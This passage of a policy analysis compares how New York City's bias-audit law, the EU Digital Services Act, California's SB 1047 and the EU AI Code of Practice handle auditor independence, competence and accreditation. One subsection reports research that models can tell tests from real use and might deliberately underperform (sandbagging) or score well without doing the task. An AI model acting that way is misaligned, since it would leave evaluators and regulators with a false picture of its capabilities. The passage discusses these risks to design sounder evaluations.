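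The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposed Rules to Implement Local Law 144 of 2021* (2022) offered replacement wording that would require the auditor to be free of financial, personal and other conflicts of interest, and to certify that the report contained all the results. The Center, a civil rights nonprofit, feared that a vendor could otherwise pressure an auditor to withhold unfavourable results.

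The department published a second draft on 23 December 2022. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, quoted the new definition, which added a general requirement of objective and impartial judgment, the words "or was", a reference to distributing the tool, and bars on employment and financial interests. The words "or was" extended the definition to past involvement, whereas the Center's wording had kept "is not involved". In the first example, the vendor now gave its data to an independent auditor instead of doing the audit itself. *New Proposed Rules for NYC's Automated Employment Decision Tools Law*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, concluded that employers could no longer use their own audit departments.

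In New York City's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023), the US Chamber of Commerce called the new definition "overly restrictive" and asked for the September wording back. So did ADP, a large payroll and human-resources software company. BABL AI welcomed the tighter rule. The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted one more change, which would require an auditor to exercise impartial judgment rather than merely be "capable of" exercising it.

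None of them got what they asked for. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted its rule in April 2023 with the same three disqualifications as the December draft, including the words "capable of". It never defined "using" or "developing", although Brown and Hickok had both shown why the definitions mattered, and it did not adopt a list of prohibited services. So the answer to Brown's June 2022 question seems to be that one firm may sell a client both advice and bias audits, as long as the advice does not amount to involvement in the tool.

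### A worked example: testing that ended on 1 March 2026

Suppose a firm finishes paid safety testing for a company on 1 March 2026 and wants to audit the company as soon as possible. The firm owns no shares in the company, does no other work for it and will charge a fixed fee. The company is of the kind each text covers: the vendor of a hiring tool in New York City, a very large platform under the DSA, or a developer of advanced models under SB 1047 and the EU Code.

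| Text | Earliest start if the testing is a disqualifying tie | Earliest start if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Never, for that tool | 2 March 2026 |
| DSA | 2 March 2027 | 2 March 2026 |
| SB 1047, had it become law | Not specified | 2 March 2026 |
| EU Code | When any dependence or control ends | 2 March 2026 |

The DSA date assumes the usual EU counting method, which excludes the day of the event that starts the period, so the twelve months run to the end of 1 March 2027. Article 37 does not define when an audit begins, so a careful platform would also wait until 2 March 2027 to sign the audit contract. It should also check that the testing ended on the date given in the final invoice. If the firm spent two days in May 2026 helping engineers act on its findings, the twelve months probably run from May.

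Under the DSA, the result depends on whether the testing was "related to the matters audited". If the firm tested whether the platform's chatbot gave dangerous advice to teenagers, the testing was plainly related, because the audit covers how the platform handles systemic risks. If the firm tested a robot in the company's warehouse, the testing was probably unrelated, and only the general bar on conflicts of interest would apply. The audit is so broad that few kinds of safety testing of a platform's public features would be unrelated to it. Calling the work a "safety audit" would not exempt it, because the exemption for audit work makes sense only for audits under Article 37.

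For a hiring tool, the result depends on whether testing counts as involvement in development. If the firm tests a finished tool and delivers a report, and the vendor changes nothing, it would be hard to describe the firm as a developer. If the vendor retrains the tool because of the report, the firm has contributed to development in Brown's broad sense of the word, though it made none of the design decisions. If the firm recommends a new cut-off score, the vendor adopts it and the firm confirms that the impact ratios have improved, a bias audit would measure the effects of the firm's own recommendation. The firm should decline that audit and, because the bar has no time limit, should decline in later years as well.

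These answers range from a one-day wait to a permanent ban. A vendor that may later want its tester as its auditor should limit the contract to measuring and reporting before testing begins, and keep a record of who decided on each change. The record cannot bind the department, but it is better evidence than a description written after a complaint.

Under SB 1047, the firm could have started at once, because the agency's regulations would not yet have been due, and the firm could have used its own tests as part of the evidence. Under the EU Code, the firm could go straight from one evaluation to the next, because its role there is to run tests.

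### How US financial auditors are regulated

Brown recommended the American rules for auditors of public companies as a model. Those rules deal separately with which services an audit firm may sell, how long one person may lead the audit, and who may move between the firm and its client. The AI texts tend not to distinguish these matters.

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lists eight kinds of service that a firm may not sell to a company while auditing it. They include bookkeeping, systems design, valuations, actuarial work, taking over the client's internal audit, and acting as its manager or lawyer. Other services, such as most tax advice, are lawful if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The list gives a compliance officer more certainty than the DSA's phrase "related to the matters audited", but a list can miss new kinds of work. A similar list for AI written in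 2022 might well have left out designing safeguards for autonomous agents.

The SEC's Rule 2-01 applies these bans throughout the "audit and professional engagement period", which includes the period that the accounts cover. Suppose the work that ended on 1 March 2026 had been a prohibited service, and the company's financial year was the calendar year. The firm could not audit the company's 2026 accounts, but it could normally audit those for 2027. For several services, including bookkeeping and systems design, the rule makes an exception if it is reasonable to conclude that the results will not be subject to audit procedures. This exception is similar to the DSA's test of subject matter.

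Section 203 of the Act limits how long individual partners can work on a company's audit, but the firm can keep the client indefinitely. The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after five consecutive years, and under the SEC's rule they must then stay away for another five. Other senior partners on the audit have a limit of seven years and a break of two. The DSA instead limits the firm, which must leave after ten years, though the same person may lead the audit for all ten. EU law on financial audits requires both partners and firms to rotate, and a firm that has reached its limit must stay away for four years. The DSA does not specify a break, so a platform could try to use another auditor for one year and then bring back the old one.

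Partner rotation would be hard on small AI auditors, which may have only one person able to lead a given audit. The SEC faced the same problem with small accountancy firms, and exempts those with fewer than five public-company clients and fewer than ten partners if the accounting oversight board reviews the engagements concerned at least once every three years. No comparable public body inspects AI audits, so an AI law could not simply copy the exemption.

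Section 206 disqualifies a whole audit firm if the company's chief executive, finance chief or other senior finance officer worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit within the year before the new audit begins. Otherwise, the remaining auditors would have to challenge a former colleague who knows how they plan their tests. None of the four AI texts has an equivalent rule. A lead evaluator could become a developer's head of safety in June, and their old team could start evaluating the developer's next model in July.

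### Harder cases

The same firm is often the obvious candidate for both **testing a system before release and auditing it afterwards**, because it already knows the system. The EU Code poses no difficulty, but the DSA does. It requires platforms to assess risks before they launch features likely to have a critical impact on those risks, so paid help with such an assessment is related to the later audit. A platform that launches a feature in January and begins its audit in September cannot use the same firm for both jobs. In New York City, even the narrow meaning of "developing" that Brown described covers pre-release testing, so such testing is riskier for a firm that wants to do the audit than the same tests on a finished product.

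**Repeat audits of the same tool.** Employers need a new bias audit every year, and vendors sometimes change a tool in response to the last one. If those changes made the auditor a participant in development, an auditor who found a problem that the vendor then fixed could not audit the tool again. Nothing in the rule suggests that the department wanted that kind of rotation, so the better reading is that an audit alone is not involvement. That reading does not extend to advice on how to fix the tool. The DSA accepts some self-review of such advice. An auditor whose opinion is not "positive" has to recommend specific measures, and if it stays on for the next year, it then examines whether the platform's response was good enough.

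**Subcontractors.** Suppose an audit firm with no past ties to a vendor hires two statisticians who designed the vendor's scoring formula. New York City's rule covers a "person or group", and the statisticians would be part of the group doing the audit, so the firm should assume that their past work disqualifies the group. The DSA's delegated regulation is clearer because it treats subcontractors as part of the auditing organisation. The position is less clear if the auditor was itself the subcontractor. A laboratory that tested a platform's algorithm for a consultancy hired by the platform could argue that it served only the consultancy. But if it later audited the platform, it would be checking its own work, and the DSA's general bar on conflicts of interest should cover that.

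The big accountancy and consulting networks consist of legally separate firms that share a name. The German member might advise a platform on its risk assessment while the Irish member audits it. Article 37 covers services to legal persons connected to the platform, but doesn't mention services by those connected to the auditor, so the Irish firm could claim that it had provided no related services itself. New York City's rule has the same gap. SEC Rule 2-01 closes it for financial audits by defining an accounting firm to include its parents, subsidiaries and associated entities, including foreign ones. A platform would be wise to use the same definition, since few outsiders would trust one member of a network to criticise another's advice.

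**People who used to work for the developer.** An engineer who helped to build a hiring tool and later joined a 400-person audit firm "was involved" in developing the tool, so they cannot audit it on their own. The rule does not settle whether "the auditor" means the whole firm or the team on the job, so it is unclear whether the new employer is also disqualified. The firm should at least keep the engineer off the team. Under the DSA, employment is not obviously a "service", so the 12-month bar may not apply to someone who left the platform last month, though the general conflict test does. Under the SEC's more exact rule, a former employee of the client may join the audit firm but may not take part in or influence the audit of any period in which they worked for the client. An evaluator under the EU Code could adopt a similar policy of its own, barring staff from taking part in or influencing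 the evaluation of models they helped to build.

### Whether strict bars remove the people who know most

ADP argued for internal auditors in comments that the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published in 2023. It said that employees who had not built a tool would often be best placed to audit it, because they understood the company's systems and its particular use of machine learning. Outside auditing was still a young industry. The US Chamber of Commerce added that third-party auditors had no universal standards or certificates, so hiring one did not guarantee a valid audit, and that the restriction would raise costs.

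ADP had an interest in the answer because it sells hiring software, but its argument has some force. An outsider may not know that a vendor changed its scoring in March, or that one large customer uses an unusual setting. But an auditor can get such facts from the people who have them without letting them write the conclusion. Under the final rule, the vendor supplies the data and the independent auditor does the analysis. The Chamber's point about missing standards is weaker, because internal auditors had no agreed standards for bias audits either. If no auditor can be certified as competent, that is little reason to prefer one whose employer sells the tool.

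A strict bar on past involvement does more harm in some kinds of audit than in others. A bias audit is mostly counting and division, and a competent statistician can quickly learn what they need to know about a tool, so excluding everyone who ever worked on it does little harm. Finding out whether a new AI model can help make a weapon or evade its own safeguards takes people who have spent months with similar models, and many of them have worked for a developer or tested for one. A lifetime bar would exclude far more of these people, adding to any general shortage of skilled evaluators. In a law on frontier models, the EU Code's lack of a look-back rule would therefore be easier to defend than a permanent bar like New York City's.

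Some rule is still justified. A ban limited to a person's own past work would stop an engineer who designed a safeguard from judging it, but not from testing another developer's model. It would also address self-review better than the DSA's twelve-month rule, since a platform may still be relying on a firm's risk assessment method long after the firm becomes eligible to audit that platform. The pressure to keep a client calls for a different remedy, such as a waiting period for paid advice or a second check on the audit. Jiahao Chen, who owns an algorithm-auditing consultancy, proposed such a check to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in 2022. He recommended that the city invest in its own auditors, who could assess whether private audits themselves needed auditing.

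## Checking technical competence

An auditor with no ties to a company may still lack the skill to examine it. The four texts differ even more on skill than on independence.

### What each text requires

| Text | Knowledge and skill | Ethics | Security and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Nothing specified | Capable of objective and impartial judgment | Nothing specified |
| DSA | Proven expertise in risk management; technical competence and capabilities | Proven objectivity and professional ethics | Confidentiality and professional secrecy |
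| SB 1047 | "Best practices for auditors" | No knowing misrepresentation in the report | Nothing specified |
| EU Code | Significant domain expertise; skill and experience in evaluating models | Conflict-of-interest policy | Security protocols; agreement to protect commercial secrets |

Local Law 144 sets no skill test for auditors but leaves them some technical decisions. According to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, the auditor decides whether an employer has enough historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. If not, the audit may use test data. The department has set neither a threshold for statistical significance nor requirements for test data. In a comment published in the department's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, asked the city to establish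 standards for auditors, but the final rule contains none.

The European Commission explains the DSA's skill criteria in recital 9 of its delegated regulation. Expertise in risk management covers both the risk that the auditor reaches a wrong conclusion and the risks that the platform creates for society. Technical competence depends on the service, so the auditor of a video platform needs to know how its recommender system works and how it affects users. In recital 10, the Commission suggests several optional kinds of proof, including practical experience in managing risks, academic work, scientific publications and experience with relevant audits.

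The word "proven" in Article 37(3), which Prighter reproduces, suggests that the auditor must already have the expertise. Recital 9 is more lenient, because it lets an auditor subcontract or otherwise obtain the expertise it lacks, as long as the platform checks that the auditor will have it in time for the audit. The Commission seems to have expected gaps in auditors' expertise, since in its explanatory memorandum, available from the Council of the European Union, it calls on them to "build the necessary expertise and tools" for assessing algorithmic systems.

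The DSA's ethics criterion favours established professions. An accountancy firm can point to its profession's code and disciplinary system, but a university laboratory that studies recommender systems may have nothing comparable. If the two form a consortium, the laboratory can rely on the accountants' expertise in risk management but not on their ethics code. The laboratory could offer other proof, such as a published research-ethics policy, but the platform would then have to defend its decision to accept that proof.

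Appendix 3.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets three conditions for an "adequately qualified" outside evaluator. First, the evaluator must have significant domain expertise in the risk and be skilled and experienced in evaluating models. Second, it must have appropriate internal and external information security protocols. Third, if it needs commercially confidential information, it must have agreed to protect it. A virologist who has never tested a model and an experienced tester who knows no virology could meet the first condition together, but neither meets it alone. Because the required expertise depends on the risk, an evaluator can be qualified to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks but not whether it helps with biological weapons.

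Appendix 3.4 has a more concrete list of qualifications for "the teams responsible for conducting the model evaluations":

- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years' work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from study or from a field with transferable knowledge.

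This list is best read as non-binding guidance for choosing outside evaluators. It is relevant to them because Appendix 3.5 has them conduct evaluations "pursuant to this Appendix 3", which includes the list, and Appendix 3.4 mentions them when it deals with staffing. But the Code calls the qualifications "indicative" and separates them with "or", so even the developer's own team can show its expertise in another way. A firm with no PhDs can therefore qualify. Appendix 3.5 separately requires experience evaluating models, so three biology professors who have never done this would not qualify.

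The Code does not specify which security protocols are appropriate for an evaluator, but its glossary describes one kind of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A developer could reasonably ask how the evaluator would withstand such a group, since a 20-person evaluator may be easier to break into than the developer. Anyone at the evaluator who might get direct access to an unreleased model's parameters, the numbers that make up the trained model, also needs a background check.

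If SB 1047's "best practices for auditors" meant those of accountants, they would have included competence and due care but given no guidance on judging a biosecurity test. The bill reduced the need for such judgment by requiring developers to write their safety protocols in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether they had followed them. An auditor could have confirmed that a developer ran every test in its protocol without knowing whether the tests were any good. The bill reserved seats on the Board of Frontier Models for experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not require auditors to have such expertise, though the agency's later regulations could have.

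### Why the skills differ

If 200 women and 200 men apply for a job and a hiring tool advances 60 of the women and 100 of the men, the selection rates are 30% and 50%. The impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. Anyone with a spreadsheet can do this calculation once the data are in order.

Interpreting the ratio takes more skill. If only ten women and ten men had applied, and the tool had advanced three women and five men, the ratio would again be 0.60. But a tool that picked eight of those 20 people at random would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. With 200 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, random selection would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 tries.

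In an example from the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule, a tool scores 168 people for "culture fit", and the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median. Only four of the 168 are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women. Two of them scored above the median, or 50%, against 75% in the highest-scoring groups, so their impact ratio is 0.67. If one more had scored above the median, the ratio would have been 1.00. The rule lets auditors exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the sample, but these four people make up 2.4%. A competent auditor would warn readers that a ratio based on four people means almost nothing, but the rule does not require a warning.

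A DSA audit needs a wider mix of people. According to *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), the platforms' risk assessments cover subjects including illegal content, human rights, elections and gender-based violence. An auditor might want to know how often a platform wrongly leaves illegal posts online after users report them. A random sample of 400 of these user reports would give that rate to within about five percentage points, at 95% confidence. A statistician can design the sample, but only someone who knows the relevant national law and language can decide whether each post is illegal. Other parts of the audit may require engineers who can collect data from the live service or try to defeat its safeguards.

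Nineteen providers published the first round of DSA audit reports at the end of 2024. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the auditors for appearing reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in any depth, especially risks from recommender systems. Vague legal duties may explain some of that reluctance, but training in financial audits is least useful for these tasks.

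Testing whether an AI model could help make a biological weapon first requires someone who understands laboratory work on pathogens. That person has to decide which steps would stop a malicious novice, write tasks about those steps and grade the answers, because a fluent but wrong protocol can look right to anyone else. The team then has to draw out the model's full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. They may give the model better instructions, software tools, more computing time or further training. They also need a version with few safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still be capable of answering.

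The number of attempts also matters. If a model solves a task 20% of the time, a single attempt will usually fail, but five attempts will include at least one success 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A determined attacker can keep trying, so the EU Code requires elicitation that at least matches what the relevant misusers could do. Developers have begun to report such details. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records results over five attempts in tests on weapons of mass destruction and, in cyber tests, flexible limits on how much text a model could process.

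Cyber tests need simulated networks to attack and engineers who can tell a model's failure from a crash in the test software. They can also be expensive. If an evaluator runs 200 tasks in four set-ups, with five attempts each, the computing alone costs €40,000 at €10 a run. The results can be dangerous too, since a successful test may produce a working exploit or a corrected laboratory protocol. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that in biosecurity even the questions and answer keys may be unsafe to publish.

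An arithmetic mistake in a bias audit can make a tool look better or worse than it is, but a poor capability test usually makes a model look safer than it is, because an unskilled evaluator misses abilities the model has. A developer in a hurry to release its model may therefore be content with an unskilled evaluator.

### Why competent evaluation is getting harder

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use much better than chance. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it (sandbagging). The EU Code's definition of deception covers this behaviour, and the Code requires evaluations that minimise the risk of it. Evaluators therefore have to make tests resemble ordinary use, compare a model's behaviour across different settings and read its written reasoning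 for signs that it suspects a test. Few people had reason to learn these skills before the 2020s, so three years of experience in a neighbouring field doesn't guarantee that an evaluator has them.

Brundage and colleagues write that a test can also fail if the developer has trained its model on the questions, or if the model finds a way to score well without doing the task. They recommend that developers promise not to look at or train on an evaluator's questions without consent. They also suggest that evaluators hide marker text in their test sets to help detect later whether a model was trained on them.

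A survey of outside testing as of December 2025 found that methods and effort varied widely, and that the success of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, depended on the testers' skill. Most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. The survey also found that outside testing paid little attention to how developers manage risk as organisations, which is most of what an auditor under SB 1047 would have examined.

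The same paper proposes four levels of assurance, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the developer. It judges the best current practice to be at the lowest level and the top two levels to be infeasible for now. So no evaluator, however well qualified, could give a regulator certainty that a developer had hidden nothing.

### How many evaluators there are

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a 2024 UK government study that identified 524 firms in the country supplying AI assurance, with more than 12,500 employees between them. Only 84 of the firms specialised in it, and "AI assurance" covers many goods and services besides testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. The paper also cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described algorithmic auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. The survey is old for such a young field,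 but it is a good reason to ask an auditor what work they have done.

These sources contain no comparable count of evaluators for the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues describe a small pool of experts, only a few of whom get early or privileged access to models. They want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund regular measurements of how much auditing the field can do and how well. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the audit requirement later cut from SB 53 had a delayed start to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

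The EU Code's experience requirement could slow that growth. Evaluators learn to test unreleased models mainly by testing them, and developers decide who gets access. If developers keep choosing the few organisations that already have experience, newcomers will find it hard to qualify. Legal risk may further reduce the supply of auditors. An audit firm with €2 million in annual revenue could not survive a lawsuit over a €500 million fall in a developer's share price. Brundage and colleagues fear that the threat of such lawsuits will lead auditors to turn down the riskiest systems, and they propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

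### When skill and independence conflict

Many of the people who best understand advanced models own shares in a company that builds them. Brundage and colleagues would relax the independence rules slightly to keep these experts available. A lead auditor could not directly own shares in the audited developer, but other members of the team could if they disclosed them. Someone who had recently left the developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical task but could not lead the audit. Other fields commonly limit the share of an auditor's fees that can come from one client to 10% or 15%, but they doubt such limits would suit a market with so few clients.

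Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in rules that evaluators can meet. The paper does acknowledge that a lead auditor could be a front for a conflicted subcontractor who does all the real work, and it suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. Signing makes lead auditors accountable, but it doesn't ensure that they understand the subcontractor's specialist work well enough to check it.

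This arrangement would also conflict with the DSA's rules if the specialist had a large stake in the platform, and probably with New York City's if the specialist owned any shares. The EU Code's test of dependence would probably allow a small shareholding, but not one that made up the specialist's life savings.

The alternative is to require less experience. Brundage and colleagues see promise in this too, and propose extra training for graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, who already have many of the technical skills. People without formal credentials could do limited tasks, such as technical analysis, while they learned. The European Commission similarly let DSA auditors acquire missing expertise after their selection. New York City went furthest by setting no skill requirements, although it has strict rules on auditors' independence.

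As with the bars on past work, the case for compromising on independence is weak in bias audits and stronger in tests for dangerous capabilities. Readers can be more sceptical of a report if they know that a tester owns shares in the developer, but they have no way to allow for a dangerous ability that the testers were too inexperienced to find. For dangerous-capability tests, a skilled specialist with a small, disclosed tie is therefore better than an independent evaluator who cannot do the work, provided that someone without ties reruns a sample of the specialist's tests.

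### Evidence to ask for

A company choosing an auditor, or a regulator reviewing the choice, can ask for five kinds of evidence. Each can mislead.

- **Named staff**, with their work histories and the number of days each will spend on the job. A firm may put a well-known virologist in its proposal and then leave the work to junior staff. The European Commission's recitals call for a DSA audit contract to specify the allocation of resources, which makes such a switch easier to detect. The EU Code lets a developer rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance that it has enough staff.
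- **Past evaluations**, ideally as full reports. An evaluator that has never found a dangerous capability may have tested only safe models, or may have tested them badly. It may also have done less than its client list suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes an arrangement in which outside testers chose their own methods, but the developer's experts rated the severity of the results and wrote the reports. Those testers gained little practice in reaching a conclusion.
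- **Reproducible methods**, including the code, settings, number of attempts and rules for grading. A plan written before the tests is especially useful, because it stops the evaluator from choosing a measure of success after seeing the results. But a flawed test gives the same wrong answer each time, and so may a test that the model recognises. An evaluator may also have good reasons to keep its questions secret, so a regulator should ask to see them in confidence before treating secrecy as a sign of weakness.
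- **Security controls**, such as who can open the results, where the evaluator stores them and when it deletes them. A written policy or a certificate may cover the head office but not a subcontractor's laptop. The evaluator should be able to show the findings of a recent test in which hired hackers tried to break in, and what it fixed afterwards.
- **Declared limits**, meaning the risks the evaluator is not competent to assess, the tests it did not run and the access it did not get. An early version of AB 1405, summarised in a California Assembly committee analysis, would have had auditors list the types of AI system they were qualified to audit, along with any qualifications they wished to mention. Auditors who describe themselves have an incentive to claim too much, and a page of standard caveats can hide the one that matters. A useful limit is specific, for example that the team had five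 days and never saw the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

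## Proving qualification without an accreditation body

When an auditor supplies its own evidence of competence, each company has to judge that evidence for itself. With accreditation, an authorised body judges it once for all of the auditor's clients. None of the four texts requires an auditor or evaluator to hold an accreditation specific to AI, so companies have to rely on credentials that mostly certify something other than AI auditing.

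### How accreditation works

Suppose a testing firm wants to certify face-recognition systems. An accreditation body assesses the firm against a published standard for firms of that kind, which covers matters such as staff competence, impartiality, record-keeping and complaints. The body's assessors read the firm's procedures and staff records, interview the people who do the work and usually watch them do some of it. If the firm passes, it receives accreditation for a defined scope, such as certifying one type of product. The accreditation body reassesses the firm periodically and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation if the firm no longer meets the standard. A firm whose only biometrics specialist resigns could lose its accreditation for that work even if no client has complained.

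Each EU member state has a single public, non-profit body that accredits auditors. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) list separate international standards for inspection bodies, testing laboratories, certifiers of management systems and certifiers of products. They work for Germany's accreditation body, so they know the system well but also have an interest in its success. A firm accredited to certify management systems has shown that it can judge how a company organises its work, but not that it can test what the company makes, so a client needs to check the scope of the accreditation.

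### Notified bodies under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, authorities check the independence and competence of some assessors before they start work. These assessors, called notified bodies, are organisations that a member state has designated to assess products against EU law. *Article 28*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires every member state to have a notifying authority that assesses, designates and monitors these bodies. A member state may have its national accreditation body do the assessment and monitoring. The notifying authority may not sell consultancy or do the work that notified bodies do, and officials who assessed an application must not decide on it.

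Member states organise this differently. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Cyprus's Commissioner of Communications is both the notifying authority and the market surveillance authority, so the same office approves the assessors and polices the products they pass.

The European Commission's *Article 31* sets out what a notified body must prove. It must be independent of the provider, of any other business with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. None of the four texts mentions competitors, although an assessor that belonged to a rival would have a reason to fail the product. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and may not offer consultancy that could conflict with their independence. This ban covers all high-risk systems, not just the client's,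 and unlike the DSA's, it has no twelve-month limit.

Article 31 also lets a notified body use the systems it assesses if it needs them for its own operations. This avoids an odd result of New York City's rule, under which a consultancy that screens its own applicants with a hiring tool apparently can never audit that tool.

The body must always have enough technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant types of AI. It may contract work out only if its own staff can evaluate that work, which addresses the risk that a lead auditor merely signs a subcontractor's findings. The body also needs suitable cybersecurity, and it needs insurance unless the state accepts liability.

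Under Article 36 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation of a body that stops meeting the requirements. Article 37 of the Act (unrelated to Article 37 of the DSA) requires the Commission to investigate when there is reason to doubt a body's competence.

Accreditation is the preferred proof of competence under the EU AI Act, but a body can rely on other documents instead. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission and other member states have two weeks to object to a body that has an accreditation certificate, and two months to object to one that relies on other documents.

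Notified bodies assess only a small part of what the EU AI Act calls high-risk AI. Jacobs and colleagues explain that the provider of a biometric system may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, and otherwise needs a notified body. Providers of high-risk systems for employment and education always assess their own systems. A hiring tool that needs an outside bias audit in New York City therefore needs no outside assessor under the AI Act. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the procedure in the relevant product law. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models, which are the subject of the EU Code.

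### The delayed timetable

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules for uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and biometrics, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up authorities and assessment arrangements.

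Article 35 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to keep a public list of notified bodies and the activities each may perform. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects that designation procedures can begin only after further EU and national implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. On that timetable, no bodies are designated under the AI Act as of December 2026.

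Some firms already have accreditation. DEKRA (2026), a large German testing company, announced on 10 March that it was the first to be accredited for biometric systems under the Act. The accreditation came from the Dutch accreditation council and covers remote identification, emotion recognition and the sorting of people by physical or behavioural traits, according to Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems*. Two weeks later, BSI (2026), the British standards and certification company, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council. Accreditation supports an application for designation but does not replace designation, so a provider that needs a notified body should check that the firm is on the Commission's list.

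Under the Omnibus, bodies already notified under certain product laws may, on some conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products apply. The bodies can therefore start assessments early, but they will need a designation under the AI Act to continue after the period ends.

The Omnibus introduces codes for the type of product, the type of biometric system and the underlying technology, so that a designation can specify what a body is competent to assess. A body designated for emotion recognition could not use that status to assess a diagnostic device. This is a better model for AI auditing than one general licence, because few organisations can do every kind of work called an "audit".

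### Who decides under the four texts

Without an accreditation requirement, the audited company decides whether its auditor qualifies, and a regulator may disagree later.

| Text | Who judges the auditor first | When a regulator can disagree | Maximum penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employer, often accepting the vendor's choice | After the audit, for example following a complaint | $500 for a first violation; $1,500 for each later one |
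| DSA | Platform, which must check before selection | After it receives the audit report | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| SB 1047 | Developer | After the audit, through a lawsuit by the attorney general | Never in force |
| EU Code | Developer, before the evaluation | When the AI Office reviews the developer's report on the model | None under the Code; 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act |

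In New York City, each day on which an employer uses a tool without a valid audit is a separate violation, so small penalties can add up. If the city rejected an auditor after the employer had used the tool on 30 days, the maximum penalty would be $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29, or $44,000 in total. The employer would also need a new audit before using the tool again.

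Under all three texts that took effect, the company bears the penalty for a bad choice of auditor, while the auditor mainly risks damage to its reputation and perhaps a contractual claim. SB 1047 would have penalised auditors too, but only for intentional or reckless violations, so an honest but incompetent auditor would have faced little risk of a penalty.

Two platforms can examine the same auditor in the same month and reach opposite conclusions, and neither conclusion binds the Commission. A regulator's silence doesn't amount to approval either, since the regulator may not have examined the auditor. The company can best protect itself by making a dated record of how it checked each criterion before it signs the contract.

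### What existing credentials certify

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), applies to firms that certify AI management systems. These systems are the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to govern its development or use of AI. An accreditation body checks the certification firm against ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification firms. The certification firm then checks its client against a different standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

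Accreditation on this basis is good evidence that a firm can audit an organisation's processes. The standard covers conflicts of interest, staff competence, surveillance and the suspension of certificates. A binding annex on audit time makes it harder for a firm to win clients by offering an implausibly quick audit. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to assess certifiers (ISO, 2025). UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, is developing accreditation for firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001.

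An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a client manages AI, and the standard sets no pass mark for a model's behaviour. A vendor could hold a valid certificate even if its hiring tool had an impact ratio of 0.6 for women. A firm accredited to issue these certificates might be well suited to the kind of audit SB 1047 described, which compared a developer's conduct with its written protocol, but the accreditation would be weak evidence that the firm could determine whether a model helps to make a pathogen.

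An accountant's licence shows that the holder has passed examinations in accounting, auditing and professional ethics, and that a professional body or regulator can discipline them. It is useful evidence for the DSA's criterion of objectivity and professional ethics, but it does not show that the accountant can sample a recommender system's outputs.

Accountants often use the international standard ISAE 3000 to give assurance on something other than past financial accounts. It covers how to plan the work, gather enough evidence, use outside experts and word a conclusion. Auditors don't receive a certificate for citing it, so a reference to ISAE 3000 in an audit report is the auditor's own statement that it followed the standard. The auditor also needs separate criteria to measure the subject against. If those criteria are vague, as many of the DSA's duties are, a firm can follow ISAE 3000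 carefully and still produce a report that readers learn little from.

Individuals can earn certificates in AI auditing or governance. ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes criteria for auditing AI, trains and tests people to become certified auditors for particular schemes, including one for New York City's bias audits. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance. These certificates show that a person studied the material and passed a test. They don't cover the employer's finances, security or other services, and they help a client only if the holder is on its audit team.

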